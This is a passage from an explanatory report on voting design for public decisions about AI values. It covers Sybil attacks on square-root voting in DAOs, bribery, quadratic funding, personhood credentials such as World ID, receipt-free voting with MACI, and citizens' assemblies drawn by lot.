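Bennett and colleagues then estimated what splitting would be worth at five large DAOs. They took each DAO's ten most recent completed proposals as of April 2026 and recounted each address's votes under several formulas. They then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to match everybody who had voted, using token prices and transaction fees from around the time of each proposal. All five DAOs count votes by tokens, so the other columns in the table are hypothetical.

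| DAO | By tokens | By square root | By fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

At Uniswap, square-root voting cuts the average cost of an attack by a factor of about 4,000. Fourth-root voting, which is meant to restrain large holders more strongly, makes an attack even cheaper. It further reduces the votes of honest participants with large wallets, while an attacker with tiny wallets mostly avoids the reduction.

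Someone who kept the $74,900 in a single wallet would have had only 1/259 of the votes needed. Without splitting the money, that person would need about 259² times as much, or roughly $5 billion. Square-root voting would therefore make a takeover some seventeen times more expensive for a buyer who uses one wallet, but four thousand times cheaper for a buyer who uses as many as possible.

Bennett and colleagues present these figures as an upper bound on what an attacker could do, because their attacker tries only to get as many votes as possible and faces no obstacle except the costs of using the blockchain. They assume that honest participants vote as they did in the past, and concede that a visible attack might bring out more voters and become more expensive. The replay also takes transaction fees as given, though someone sending transactions from a huge number of wallets could push them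 up. But these corrections would have to be enormous to close the gap, and defenders may turn up too late, as they did at Term Labs.

Honest holders could also start splitting their tokens. If everyone did, votes would again be proportional to tokens, and the group would also pay a lot in fees. Holders who never learn that they should split lose the most from the formula.

### Collusion, bribery and knowledge

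Participants who can't open extra accounts can still gain votes by cooperating. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and care about different projects. Separately, each can cast 10 votes for their favourite. If both put 50 credits on each project, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) proves that a factor of √2 is the most such a pair can gain. If a hundred voters did the same with a hundred projects, each project would get 100 votes instead of 10, the same tenfold gain as one person with a hundred wallets.

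Participants can collude even when they have equal budgets and the organizers have checked everyone's identity. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* calls collusion the method's most worrying disadvantage. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) compares similar cooperation in politics to forming a party, which most people don't regard as cheating. The comparison is fair when participants openly agree on a common programme, but less so when they trade support for things they don't want, because the results then no longer show how much anyone cares.

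Square-root voting can also make bribery cheaper. Suppose one holder has 10,000 tokens, a hundred others have 100 each, and each small holder would sell their votes for $5. Under token weighting, bribing all the small holders costs $500 and buys exactly half of the votes. Under square-root voting, the large holder has 100 votes and the small holders have 1,000 between them, so a briber can buy a majority by paying 56 of them a total of $280. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) proves that bribery gets cheaper in general if the small holders' price stays the same. Its later version, *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), adds that the price may well rise where members take decisions seriously, because their votes have become more decisive. There is little reason to expect such a rise in a group where most people ignore the proposals.

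On questions of fact, the rising price of votes can limit the influence of the people who know most. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* finds that quadratic voting combines preferences well when voters are fully informed but can do worse than linear voting when they are uncertain, because the cost discourages better-informed voters from conveying all they know. Under the logarithmic weights from the second section, a voter who is right 90 percent of the time should have 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60 percent of the time. Under quadratic voting, casting 5.4 times as many votes costs about 29 times as much, so the better-informed voter may cast fewer or not vote at all.

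### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

The largest field trials have used a related formula to distribute money. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). People donate to projects they like, and a sponsor adds enough to bring each project's total to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where cᵢ is the donation from person i. A project with one donor who gives $100 gets $100, with no addition from the sponsor. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. In practice the sponsor has a fixed fund and scales the additions down to fit it.

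*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* describes collusion and fraud as the formula's central vulnerabilities. One donor with $100 could pose as a hundred people and collect the $9,900. The paper recommends checking identities, auditing small groups that bring in large sums, and imposing fines much larger than the gains from cheating.

Project owners can also support each other. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by letting the other down. Suppose two owners have $100 each. If both give $50 to each project, each project receives $200 instead of $100. But if one owner breaks the deal and puts all $100 into his own project, it receives about $291 and the other project receives $50. Such deals are therefore fragile between strangers who meet once, but are likely to hold better among people who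 take part in every round and can check one another's donations on a public blockchain. The incentive to make such deals is also weaker when the sponsor's fund is small.

Gitcoin, an organization that finances open-source software for Ethereum, used quadratic funding in its first 23 numbered rounds and now says it has moved beyond it to several methods. The twenty-fourth round, in October 2025, combined quadratic funding with retrospective rewards, conviction voting and experts who allocate money in their own fields, according to Gitcoin's *Announcing* (2025). Gitcoin's Grants Lab had dissolved in mid-2025, according to the organization's budget request for 2026. In its *2026 strategy*, Gitcoin planned the next round as a mix of grants, yield and selective investments in a single field. In November 2026, participants in Gitcoin's forum were discussing "transition stewards" and a small pilot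 called love.fund.

Gitcoin says it changed course because its mission had become too diffuse, so its retreat doesn't prove that fake donors defeated the formula. The trials did show that organizers can run quadratic funding for years with real money. In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues put the total distributed by Gitcoin, Optimism and a third program, Octant, at more than $150 million. After six years of experiments, they still list among the unsolved problems the question of whose preferences the money should reflect. Gitcoin also acknowledges that quadratic voting requires strictly limiting each person to one budget, which nobody can yet enforce perfectly on a blockchain.

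### Holding periods and deposits

One fix is to make votes depend on time as well as tokens. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, 2025) covers vote-escrow systems, a newer model in which people lock their tokens to get votes and usually get more for a longer lock. If the maximum lock is four years, for instance, 100 tokens might carry 100 votes when locked for four years and 25 when locked for one.

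Conviction voting instead lets support for a proposal build up while voters leave their tokens behind it. In a typical version, the support on day t is

yₜ = α·yₜ₋₁ + x

where x is the number of tokens behind the proposal and α sets how much of the previous day's support carries over. With α = 0.9 and 100 tokens, support is 100 on the first day and about 522 on the seventh, and it approaches 1,000. The proposal passes when support crosses a threshold, so a patient minority can get something through without a majority on any single day.

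Both methods limit the influence of people who acquire tokens just before a vote. The Beanstalk attacker, who held borrowed assets for one transaction, would have had almost no influence. Locks also make it harder to win a vote and sell the tokens the next day. In a theoretical model, *DAO Governance* finds that long-term incentives and tokens that are hard to sell can reduce the harm that concentrated ownership does to a platform's growth.

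But time rules don't reduce the advantage of wealth among people who wait equally long. In the conviction formula, 1,000 tokens always build ten times as much support as 100 tokens. Adding a square root doesn't solve this without an identity check. Tamai and Kasahara's *DAO voting mechanism resistant to whale and collusion problems* proposes combining quadratic voting with token locks, but a holder can lock tokens in a hundred wallets for four years as easily as in one. Bennett and colleagues point out that an attacker planning a large theft can also fund the wallets months ahead.

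Refundable deposits reduce the number of votes an attacker can get by splitting tokens across wallets, but they also reduce what the attacker loses in fees. Suppose the group from the splitting example requires a deposit of 10 tokens per wallet on top of the fee of 0.01. The attacker with 10,000 tokens can now afford only about 500 wallets and gets 1,580 votes, down from 50,000. That is still nearly sixteen times the honest total, and because the deposits are returned afterwards, the attacker loses only about 5 tokens in fees, compared with 5,000 before. The group could keep the deposits of anyone caught splitting, or charge more for each further wallet a person opens. Both rules require the group to know which wallets belong to the same person, in which case it could count them as one.

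### Two chambers and a minimum number of people

A group can also require a proposal to pass two votes under different rules. Bennett and colleagues suggest one chamber that uses a square-root formula and another that counts tokens. At Uniswap, an attacker who captured the square-root chamber for $74,900 would still have to pay the full cost of capturing the token-counting chamber.

That would restore the protection that token voting already gives, but it would barely restrain the people who control the token chamber. A group of investors with most of the tokens would need only about $74,900 more to win the square-root chamber as well. To limit the power of wealth, one chamber has to base its votes on something that people can't easily buy more of.

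Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, tried this. Token holders voted in its Token House. In April 2022 it added a Citizens' House, which did not weight votes by tokens, according to Yellow's *Optimism launches Season 8 governance overhaul with 4 stakeholder groups*. After the Season 8 overhaul, the Citizens' House represented the blockchains that use Optimism's software, the applications built on them, and their users. These three groups and the token holders all had a say in upgrades to the shared software, and two upgrades passed under this process in Season 8, according to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9*.

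In 2026, at the end of the ninth season, the Optimism Foundation paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. Optimism's *Governance Update #12* attributes the pause to low and falling participation and a change in Optimism's business. Its customers are increasingly large companies, which can decline an upgrade or run the software themselves, so the Foundation thinks they need less protection through votes. This is plausible for companies that can leave, but it hardly addresses ordinary users, who were also losing their votes. One participant replied by asking what would now prevent a gradual drift towards plutocratic capture.

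The Foundation could make this decision because the chamber had never been fully independent of it. In the earlier *Petition*, getty.gfxlabs.eth complained that neither house could execute code and that both relied on the Foundation even to create proposals. A second chamber with this little power checks wealthy token holders only as long as the organization that set it up wants it to. An AI developer could suspend a public assembly on its model's values just as easily.

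Bennett and colleagues also suggest a simpler safeguard, an identity quorum, which requires a proposal to win the weighted vote and also get a yes from at least k verified people. With k = 1,000, half a million wallets belonging to one person would no longer be enough. The attacker would have to find, bribe or fake a thousand participants, which would cost $50,000 at $50 each. That might protect a vote on a small grant, but not a treasury of $30 million. Raising k makes an attack more expensive but, like raising a token quorum, blocks legitimate proposals when few people take part.

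Even a perfect identity quorum lets wealth affect the result. The thousand people can block a proposal that large holders want, but they can't pass one that large holders oppose. A group that can verify a thousand people could also give each of them 100 credits, or one vote, and leave tokens out of the decision. The section "How can a process make sure that each person counts once?" covers how reliably a group can verify people.

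## How can a process make sure that each person counts once?

A thousand yes votes limit a rich token holder's power only if they come from a thousand different people. One person can open many wallets, and Bennett and colleagues proved that large holders can defeat square-root voting by doing so. A group that wants equal weights therefore has to find out something about the people behind the accounts. It can run an open process, which admits anyone who proves they are one person with one account, or a closed process, which lets only a small number of people chosen by lot vote. The open process is vulnerable to fake accounts, while the closed one can end up with an unrepresentative sample because most people decline the invitation.

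### Why the group has to trust someone

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large network of strangers cannot in practice exclude fake identities on its own. He considered computers whose only information about one another comes from messages. Without an authority to vouch for accounts, a computer has two ways to test whether two accounts have different owners. It can set them a task too big for one owner, or check with accounts it has already accepted.

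Suppose the task is a puzzle that a cheap laptop can solve in a minute. An attacker with a thousand times the computing power can solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and open a thousand accounts. The group can't make the puzzle harder without shutting out people with cheap laptops. It also has to test everyone at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can keep solving puzzles and opening accounts.

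Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If each newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, five members who work together can approve any number of fake identities. Even an attacker working alone can get fakes approved, because honest members check newcomers at different times. The attacker can present one identity to the first five members, another to the next five, and so on, ending up with 2,000 identities in a group of 10,000 honest members.

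A group could prevent one person from posing as several if its members had nearly equal resources, if everyone checked everyone else at the same time, and if each newcomer needed more people to vouch for them than there were attackers. Douceur thought that no large system could meet these conditions. The alternative is an authority that certifies people's identities, and groups often rely on one without noticing. For example, a website that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. But the authority must still make sure that each person gets only one certificate, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for doing this.

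Because people have bodies, they can be tested in a way that Douceur's computers could not. The computer scientist Bryan Ford has proposed "pseudonym parties", where everyone in an area gathers at the same hour and receives one anonymous token on the way out. Nobody can attend two parties at once, so this works as a simultaneous test of attendance instead of computing power. Idena, a blockchain project, tried something similar online by having all its members solve picture puzzles at the same time. It had several thousand members in April 2022, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

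### AI systems that pass as people

Online tests need tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, and few are left. Adler and colleagues judged in 2024 that capable AI could get past CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out programs), and increasingly past selfies with an identity card and live video calls. Phone numbers and email addresses don't depend on a test, but anyone can get several.

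Opinion surveys, a common way to ask the public about AI, have been especially exposed to fake respondents. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with an AI agent he had built to answer online surveys. The agent kept up a consistent invented person, with an age, an education and matching opinions. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that survey companies use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. So few were enough because those polls were nearly tied. The experiment shows that a coherent answer is no longer evidence that a person gave it, though it doesn't measure how many real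 survey respondents are machines. A developer that surveys a thousand people about its model's behaviour and decides a close question by majority has the same weakness.

AI systems can also pose as people in a discussion. Over several months, until early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as a trauma counsellor or as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them, and the researchers dropped their plan to publish after an outcry. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that one operator could soon run thousands of personas that remember past conversations, coordinate with each other and imitate a consensus, though they did not document a campaign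 on that scale. Much cruder methods have already produced fake comments in bulk. Adler and colleagues report that when the US communications regulator asked for comments on net neutrality in 2017, it received nearly 18 million that bots had generated.

### Irises

World ID, from Tools for Humanity, is the best-known attempt to use people's bodies to check that each person registers only once. A person looks into the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the iris, and software turns the picture into a long string of ones and zeros. Strings from two different eyes differ at about half of their positions, while two scans of the same eye differ at far fewer. If a new string is too close to one already on file, the system refuses the registration. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, so a public vote on OpenAI's models that relied on World ID would depend on a firm with close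 ties to the developer.

Every newcomer has to pass this comparison with everyone already enrolled, so small errors add up. Let f be the chance that two different people match by accident, and N the number of people enrolled. The chance of wrongly refusing an honest newcomer is then

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Suppose f, the chance of wrongly matching a newcomer to any one enrolled person, is one in a billion. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly refuse 1.8 percent of newcomers, but with 8 billion enrolled it would refuse nearly all of them. A worldwide system therefore needs a far lower error rate. Its designers can lower the rate by requiring a closer match before refusing anyone, but then more people will register twice.

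Once registered, people don't show their iris again. The phone keeps a secret number and uses it to produce a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the secret belongs to someone on the list of registered people without learning anything else. The phone also computes a code from the secret and the name of the vote. A second ballot from the same person would carry the same code, so the organizers can reject it. The code would be different in another vote, and nobody could link the two codes.

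World reported more than 39 million users in July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*. Its Orbs had verified more than 18 million of them, or about 0.2 percent of humanity. World now also offers two weaker levels of verification, according to Zonebourse's *Sam Altman veut scanner vos yeux pour sauver Internet des IA*. One reads the chip in an official identity document, and the other needs only a selfie. A process that accepted the selfie level would be open to the forgeries that Adler and colleagues describe. World's reach may also shrink in some places, as Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports layoffs, a plan to cut back in most markets, and a new focus on companies in five rich countries.

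Much of World's legal trouble comes from paying people to be scanned. In Kenya, it gave people tokens worth about 7,000 shillings for a scan, and the government suspended it in 2023. In May 2025, the High Court ordered World to delete the data because it had not adequately assessed the risks and had induced people to consent by offering cryptocurrency, according to Nairobi Leo's *Gov’t Issues Update on Deletion of Kenyans’ Data Collection by Worldcoin*. The regulator confirmed the deletion in January 2026, according to Capital News' *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026). Colombia's regulator also objected to the payments, and on 18 June 2026 it rejected the companies' last appeal against closure, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*.

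European regulators have focused on how World handles personal data. IAPP's *Spain's National Court backs AEPD's Worldcoin decision* (2024) reports that Spain's data protection authority stopped World's processing there in 2024 and that the National Court backed the authority. BayLDA (2024), the Bavarian authority, warned of "fundamental data protection risks". In a decision published online by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), BayLDA reprimanded the foundation behind World for storing iris codes as plain text until May 2024 and ordered it to erase the codes it still processed. DL News reports that World appealed and said it no longer had the codes.

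World now encrypts the codes and splits them into pieces that separate systems hold. It argued in Colombia that the pieces are no longer personal data. The regulator replied that they remain personal data as long as the system can still identify the person, according to ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia*. This poses a difficulty for any biometric design, because a system has to keep data that distinguishes a person from others in order to recognize them when they come back. Splitting the codes makes theft much harder, but it can't remove the link between the data and the person without also removing the check for duplicates.

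### Friends and documents

BrightID uses people's relationships instead of biometrics. Users connect by scanning a code on each other's phones and state how well they know the other person. Newcomers without friends in the system could join a group video call and meet a host. Software then analyses the whole network to identify which accounts are probably unique.

*SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) is a well-known version of this analysis. An attacker can create a million fake accounts and connect them all to one another, but each connection to the honest part of the network requires a real person who is careless, deceived or bribed. If there are few such connections, a path that starts with an honest user and follows connections at random will rarely enter the fake part. An honest user accepts another account only if their paths cross. In a network of a million people, SybilGuard still let in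 roughly 2,000 fake accounts for each connection between the fake and honest parts. Its successor, SybilLimit, cut this to around ten.

The method assumes that honest people are well connected to one another. Bimal Viswanath and colleagues found in 2010 that such defences in effect detect tightly knit communities, so they can misclassify a remote village, or speakers of a small language, as a cluster of fake identities. Vouching systems have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, where members vouch for newcomers who submit a video, had about 17,000 members in 2022, according to Adler and colleagues.

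Governments can reach far more people. India's Aadhaar system has issued numbers to more than a billion people after checking their fingerprints and irises for duplicates. EU countries must offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and British Columbia already issues a credential that shows its holder is a person. Many passports have a chip with data that the issuing state has signed. A phone can read the chip, check the signature and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the holder has a valid passport, without revealing the holder's name.

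Passports can't ensure that each person counts once, because they show citizenship and someone with two nationalities can have two. Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official document, and refugees may lose theirs. A group that relies on documents must also trust the states that issue them. A government could try to sway a worldwide vote on how an AI model describes its leaders by issuing documents for people who don't exist or withholding them from dissidents.

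Identity checks that use documents are also subject to biometric law, because companies usually compare the photograph on the document with the user's face. Yoti, a private digital identity service, was due to withdraw its app from Spanish app stores on 10 September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that existing users keep the app but get no more updates, and that an appeal could reverse the withdrawal.

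### Privacy, inclusion and fraud

Adler and colleagues set two requirements that any of these methods would have to meet to issue a personhood credential, which is a digital certificate that its holder is a person. The issuer must give each person at most one credential. People must also be able to use it under a different pseudonym with each service, so that nobody can link their activities even if the issuer and the services share all their data. The proposal doesn't favour a particular method, though three of its many authors worked at OpenAI.

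The first requirement is the one that matters for counting votes, and it applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one could exclude people or abuse their data, and those people would have no other issuer to turn to. With several issuers, a person can get a few credentials, but the number must stay limited, because unlimited credentials would not constrain anyone.

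That compromise suits a social network, where a few extra accounts do little harm, better than a close vote. If the group of five from the first section accepted credentials from three issuers, the fifth participant could open two extra accounts and reverse the result. The group could accept only one issuer, but that would bring back the single authority. It could also have the issuers compare their lists to find people with more than one credential, but then each issuer would learn who is registered with the others.

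Lost phones cause a similar conflict. An issuer that doesn't know which credential belongs to whom can't cancel the lost one when it issues a replacement, so a person who falsely reports a loss gets two votes. Recording who holds each credential would let the issuer cancel the old one, but a government could demand that record. Credentials that soon expire limit the damage, but everyone must renew more often, which Adler and colleagues expect to be hardest on older people and others less used to technology. For a single vote, the organizers can more simply refuse any credential issued after a certain date.

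The three aims therefore conflict. A stricter check for duplicates requires more data about people and excludes more of those who can't or won't provide it. A developer could reasonably accept weak checks for a survey it treats as advice, because a few duplicates would change little. If the result binds the developer, more people have a reason to cheat, so the checks have to be stricter.

### Real people with votes for sale

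A credential shows that a person once enrolled, but not who is using it now. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if people can secretly lend their credentials, and something close to this happened to World early on. In 2023 the press reported that resellers in China were offering verified World accounts for about $30 or less. Periodically asking people to reconfirm their identity makes a stolen account less useful, but a willing seller can do this for the buyer.

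Sellers can also keep the account and rent out the vote, which is easiest to observe in token voting. LobbyFi collects votes from token holders, who keep their tokens and receive a share of the income, and offers the votes on each proposal at a fixed price or by auction. In April 2025 a buyer paid it 5 ether, roughly $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million tokens of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. The buyer used them to back a candidate for a committee that would oversee the DAO's operations. The tokens were worth about $6.5 million, so renting their votes cost around 0.15 percent of the price of buying them.

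LobbyFi's defenders can say that it made an existing trade visible, since anyone could see the price and offer more. This openness let Arbitrum's delegates discover the purchase and argue about it. But the renter had even less to lose than the exchanges that voted on Steem, because any fall in the token's price would hurt holders who had never looked at the candidates. In a vote with one ballot per person, a rental market would fully restore weighting by money, even though every ballot would still come from a verified person.

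People can also rent out their votes in secret. In 2018 Philip Daian and colleagues described what they called a dark DAO, an automated vote-buying scheme that would run inside secure computer chips. Participants would hand over limited control of their votes and get paid automatically, while outsiders could not tell who had joined or whether the scheme existed. Identity checks can't stop this, because every participant is a real person. Researchers have proposed requiring voters to prove that they alone have full access to their keys, but this excludes people who keep their keys in certain kinds of protected hardware, including some who do so for good security reasons.

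People can also trade votes without money. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, so each could vote for the other's candidate. A federal appeals court later held that the US Constitution protected such swaps. Swaps are less objectionable than sales because wealth gives neither side an advantage. A secret ballot also makes a promise to swap impossible to enforce.

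### Ballots that prove nothing to a buyer

Vote buyers want evidence that they got what they paid for. Victoria and South Australia introduced secret ballots on government-printed papers in 1856, partly to deny landlords and bribers that evidence. If a buyer pays $50 per vote and only one seller in five votes as promised, each vote delivered costs $250, and the buyer can't find out which seller delivered it.

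Online voting needs more than a ballot hidden from strangers, because voters could show a vote buyer their own screen. In 1994, the cryptographers Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra defined a stronger condition called receipt-freeness, which requires that voters be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to. Estonia, where citizens can vote online with their identity cards, comes close to this by letting them vote again. Only the last online vote counts, and a paper ballot overrides it, so a buyer who watches someone vote can't be sure that vote will count.

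MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure), which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin outlined in 2019, applies this idea to votes on a blockchain. Each eligible voter registers a key, which works like a personal signature. Voters sign their ballots with it, encrypt them so that only a coordinator can read them, and post them publicly. They can also post an encrypted message that replaces their key with a new one. This message looks like every other message on the blockchain, but it invalidates any ballot later signed with the old key.

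Suppose a buyer offers Ana $50 to vote for a chatbot that gives its own opinion on abortion. Ana can take the money, sign that ballot with her old key and show the buyer everything about it. If she has secretly changed her key, the ballot is invalid, and she casts her real vote with the new one. The buyer can't tell whether she has changed her key. When voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages, discards the invalid ones and publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof that they follow from the posted messages.

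Voters don't have to trust the coordinator to count correctly, because anyone can check the proof, and a missing message would be obvious on a public blockchain. This protection fails if everyone who generated the proof system's starting values conspired, since together they could forge proofs. The coordinator can also read every vote, and could tell a vote buyer which sellers cheated. If several organizations share the decryption key, votes stay secret unless enough of them collude.

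The system also can't protect a voter who lets the buyer register the key, because only the buyer can then change it. It doesn't hide whether an account took part, so someone can still pay people not to vote. In small groups, the totals can reveal how people voted. If all five members of a group vote to lay out both sides, anyone who bribed one of them to vote otherwise knows that the bribe failed.

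Buyers could instead promise everyone a reward if the buyer's side wins, which requires no evidence about individual votes. This works poorly in large groups. If a vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the result, a promise of $10 makes voting the buyer's way worth only one cent more. The same promise would be a real temptation in a panel of a dozen people.

When people vote on behalf of others, secrecy removes the public scrutiny that may have restrained the Pirate Party's delegates. A process with delegates could keep ordinary ballots secret and make the delegates' votes public, but vote buyers would then concentrate on the delegates.

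### Drawing participants by lot

Sortition means choosing participants by lot. The organizers have to verify only the few people they draw, rather than everyone who might be interested, and can meet them in person. Fake personas have little chance of being selected if the invitations go to real addresses and the panel doesn't meet only online. Most people get no vote, but ideally everyone has the same chance of being drawn.

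Organizers of most citizens' assemblies choose members in two stages. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen households and ask who is willing to take part. They then draw the panel from the volunteers, with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, so that the panel resembles the population. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organizers invited 30,000 households, got about 1,700 volunteers and aimed for a panel of 110.

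With half a dozen quotas, the organizers of the second draw can't simply pick names until the panel is full, because they may be left with no combination of volunteers that meets every quota. Earlier software filled the places one at a time, starting with the scarcest kind of person, and tried again if it failed. It produced valid panels but didn't control each volunteer's chance of selection. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (*Nature*, 2021), Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues found that this method gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, even when it was possible to give everyone a substantial one.

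Their algorithm works with whole panels. It gives each panel P that satisfies the quotas a probability p(P). Volunteer i's chance of selection is then the sum

πᵢ = Σ p(P), over all panels P that include i

The algorithm finds the lottery in which the smallest πᵢ is as large as possible, then makes the second smallest as large as possible without reducing the first, and so on. This rule is called leximin. There are too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds others only if they would improve the lottery.

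Suppose a two-person panel must have one man and one woman, one of them young and the other old. Each valid pair is either a young woman and an old man or an old woman and a young man. The table compares leximin with a lottery in which all 18 valid pairs are equally likely.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance each if all pairs are equally likely | Chance each under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 1 | 50% | 75% |
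| Old men | 9 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Old women | 3 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Young men | 3 | 16.7% | 8.3% |

Leximin raises the lowest chance of selection from 5.6 to 8.3 percent, the highest possible under the quotas. But the young woman is nine times as likely to be chosen as anyone else, because no other young women volunteered. Quotas conflict with equal chances whenever some groups volunteer less than others, and leximin only makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow. Organizers had used it to select more than 40 assemblies by the time the *Nature* paper appeared.

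Outsiders may wonder whether the organizers ran the program until they liked the result. In a follow-up, Flanigan and colleagues showed how to turn the lottery into a list of, say, 1,000 panels that keeps each volunteer's chance of selection almost the same. The organizers can publish the list without names, then draw a three-digit number in front of an audience to choose the panel.

### Who says yes

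Flanigan and colleagues say that usually only 2 to 5 percent of people accept an invitation. Those who accept differ from the general population. About 63 percent of the volunteers for Climate Assembly UK had the highest level of education that the organizers recorded, compared with 27 percent of the population. Quotas corrected the makeup of the panel, but only for characteristics that the organizers had measured.

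Suppose the organizers of a panel on AI invite 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are very worried about AI and 8,000 are not. If 9 percent of the worried people and 1.5 percent of the others accept, the pool has 180 worried volunteers and 120 others. Worried people are a fifth of those invited but three fifths of the pool, and they would probably make up about three fifths of a panel drawn with quotas only for age, sex and region. The organizers could correct this with a quota for attitudes to AI, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change. That quota would not correct for other things that make people more likely to accept, such as trust in institutions or free weekends, and volunteers could misstate their attitude to improve their chances of selection.

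Letters to households create a smaller inequality. If each address has the same chance of getting a letter and only one person per address may reply, someone who lives alone is five times as likely to get to reply as an adult who shares a home with four other adults. Organizers can correct for this by weighting each address by the number of adults who live there, if they know it.

Low acceptance of invitations weakens the claim that everyone had an equal chance. Each person had a similar chance of being invited, but people with little money, time or confidence were much less likely to get a seat. An open vote has the same problem, often in a worse form, because people can take part without an invitation and nobody applies quotas to those who turn up.

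### Bribes before and after the draw

A lottery makes it hard to know whom to bribe. Suppose a panel of 100 is drawn from 300 volunteers in a population of a million adults. Before the invitations go out, each adult has one chance in 10,000 of a seat, so a briber who wants 51 seats on average would have to pay 510,000 people. At $1,000 each, that would cost $510 million. Once the list of volunteers exists, 153 bribes are enough, at a cost of $153,000. After the draw, the briber needs only 51, which cost $51,000.

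A briber could save money by promising to pay only those who are drawn, but would have to make an illegal or at least scandalous offer to half a million people and hope that none of them reveals it. Campaigners could more cheaply and legally urge sympathizers to accept an invitation if they get one. This has little effect if only a random few are invited. It would work far better if anyone could volunteer, so an organizer who advertises for participants instead of mailing invitations at random loses much of the lottery's protection.

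The ancient Athenians dealt with the danger after the draw by keeping the time between the draw and the verdict short. They assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of a trial, and the trial was over by evening. A panel on AI values needs several weekends to learn about its subject, so its organizers have to protect it in other ways, such as keeping members' names private until the end, forbidding contact with companies that have a stake in the result, and using a secret ballot. The organizers always know the names, as the coordinator in MACI knows the votes, which is a good reason not to let the developer run the panel.

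Payment mainly helps people attend who couldn't otherwise afford the lost wages or childcare. France paid the members of its climate convention about €86 a day, in line with the allowance for jurors, and covered travel and other costs. Such payments are too small to offset a large bribe, though a member who would forfeit the money and face public disgrace has a little more to lose by accepting one. Payment also gives impostors a reason to apply, so the organizers have to check identities more carefully as the fee rises. Unlike World's tokens in Kenya, the fee compensates people for their time, but a member who depends on it may still hesitate to annoy whoever pays.

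Short terms limit what a briber gets for the money, because a bought member soon leaves and chance picks the successor. Members who can't serve again also have no campaign to finance and no donors to please. A company could still offer them jobs afterwards, which a ban of a year or two would make less tempting. The price of short terms is inexperience. Every new panel has to learn from the same permanent staff and experts, and if one company selects them, it can influence panel after panel without bribing anyone. ("What influence remains when every vote counts the same?" covers this and the question of who dominates the discussion.)

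## What influence remains when every vote counts the same?

Suppose the members of a panel on AI values are drawn by lot, nobody has bribed them, and each will cast one secret ballot. Someone still chose their question, wrote the options and invited the experts. Some members will talk more than others, someone will summarize the discussion, and outsiders with money may try to persuade the members. These influences change the ratings added up by the formula from the first section, or the options people get to rate, but they don't change the formula's weights.

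### The order of votes and the list of options

Suppose 99 people, in three groups of 33, must decide how a chatbot answers questions about abortion. It can lay out both sides, give an opinion or decline to answer. Group A wants a useful answer and finds a balanced one most useful. Group B thinks giving right and wrong equal treatment is worse than silence. Group C wants the chatbot to stay out of it or, failing that, not to take sides.

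| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both sides | Opinion | Decline |
| B | Opinion | Decline | Both sides |
| C | Decline | Both sides | Opinion |

By 66 votes to 33 in each case, the panel prefers presenting both sides over giving an opinion, giving an opinion over declining, and declining over presenting both sides. These preferences form a cycle, a possibility that Condorcet also described. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third option wins, so the order of the votes determines the result.

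| First vote | Winner | Option added in the second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides or opinion | Both sides | Decline | Decline |
| Opinion or decline | Opinion | Both sides | Both sides |
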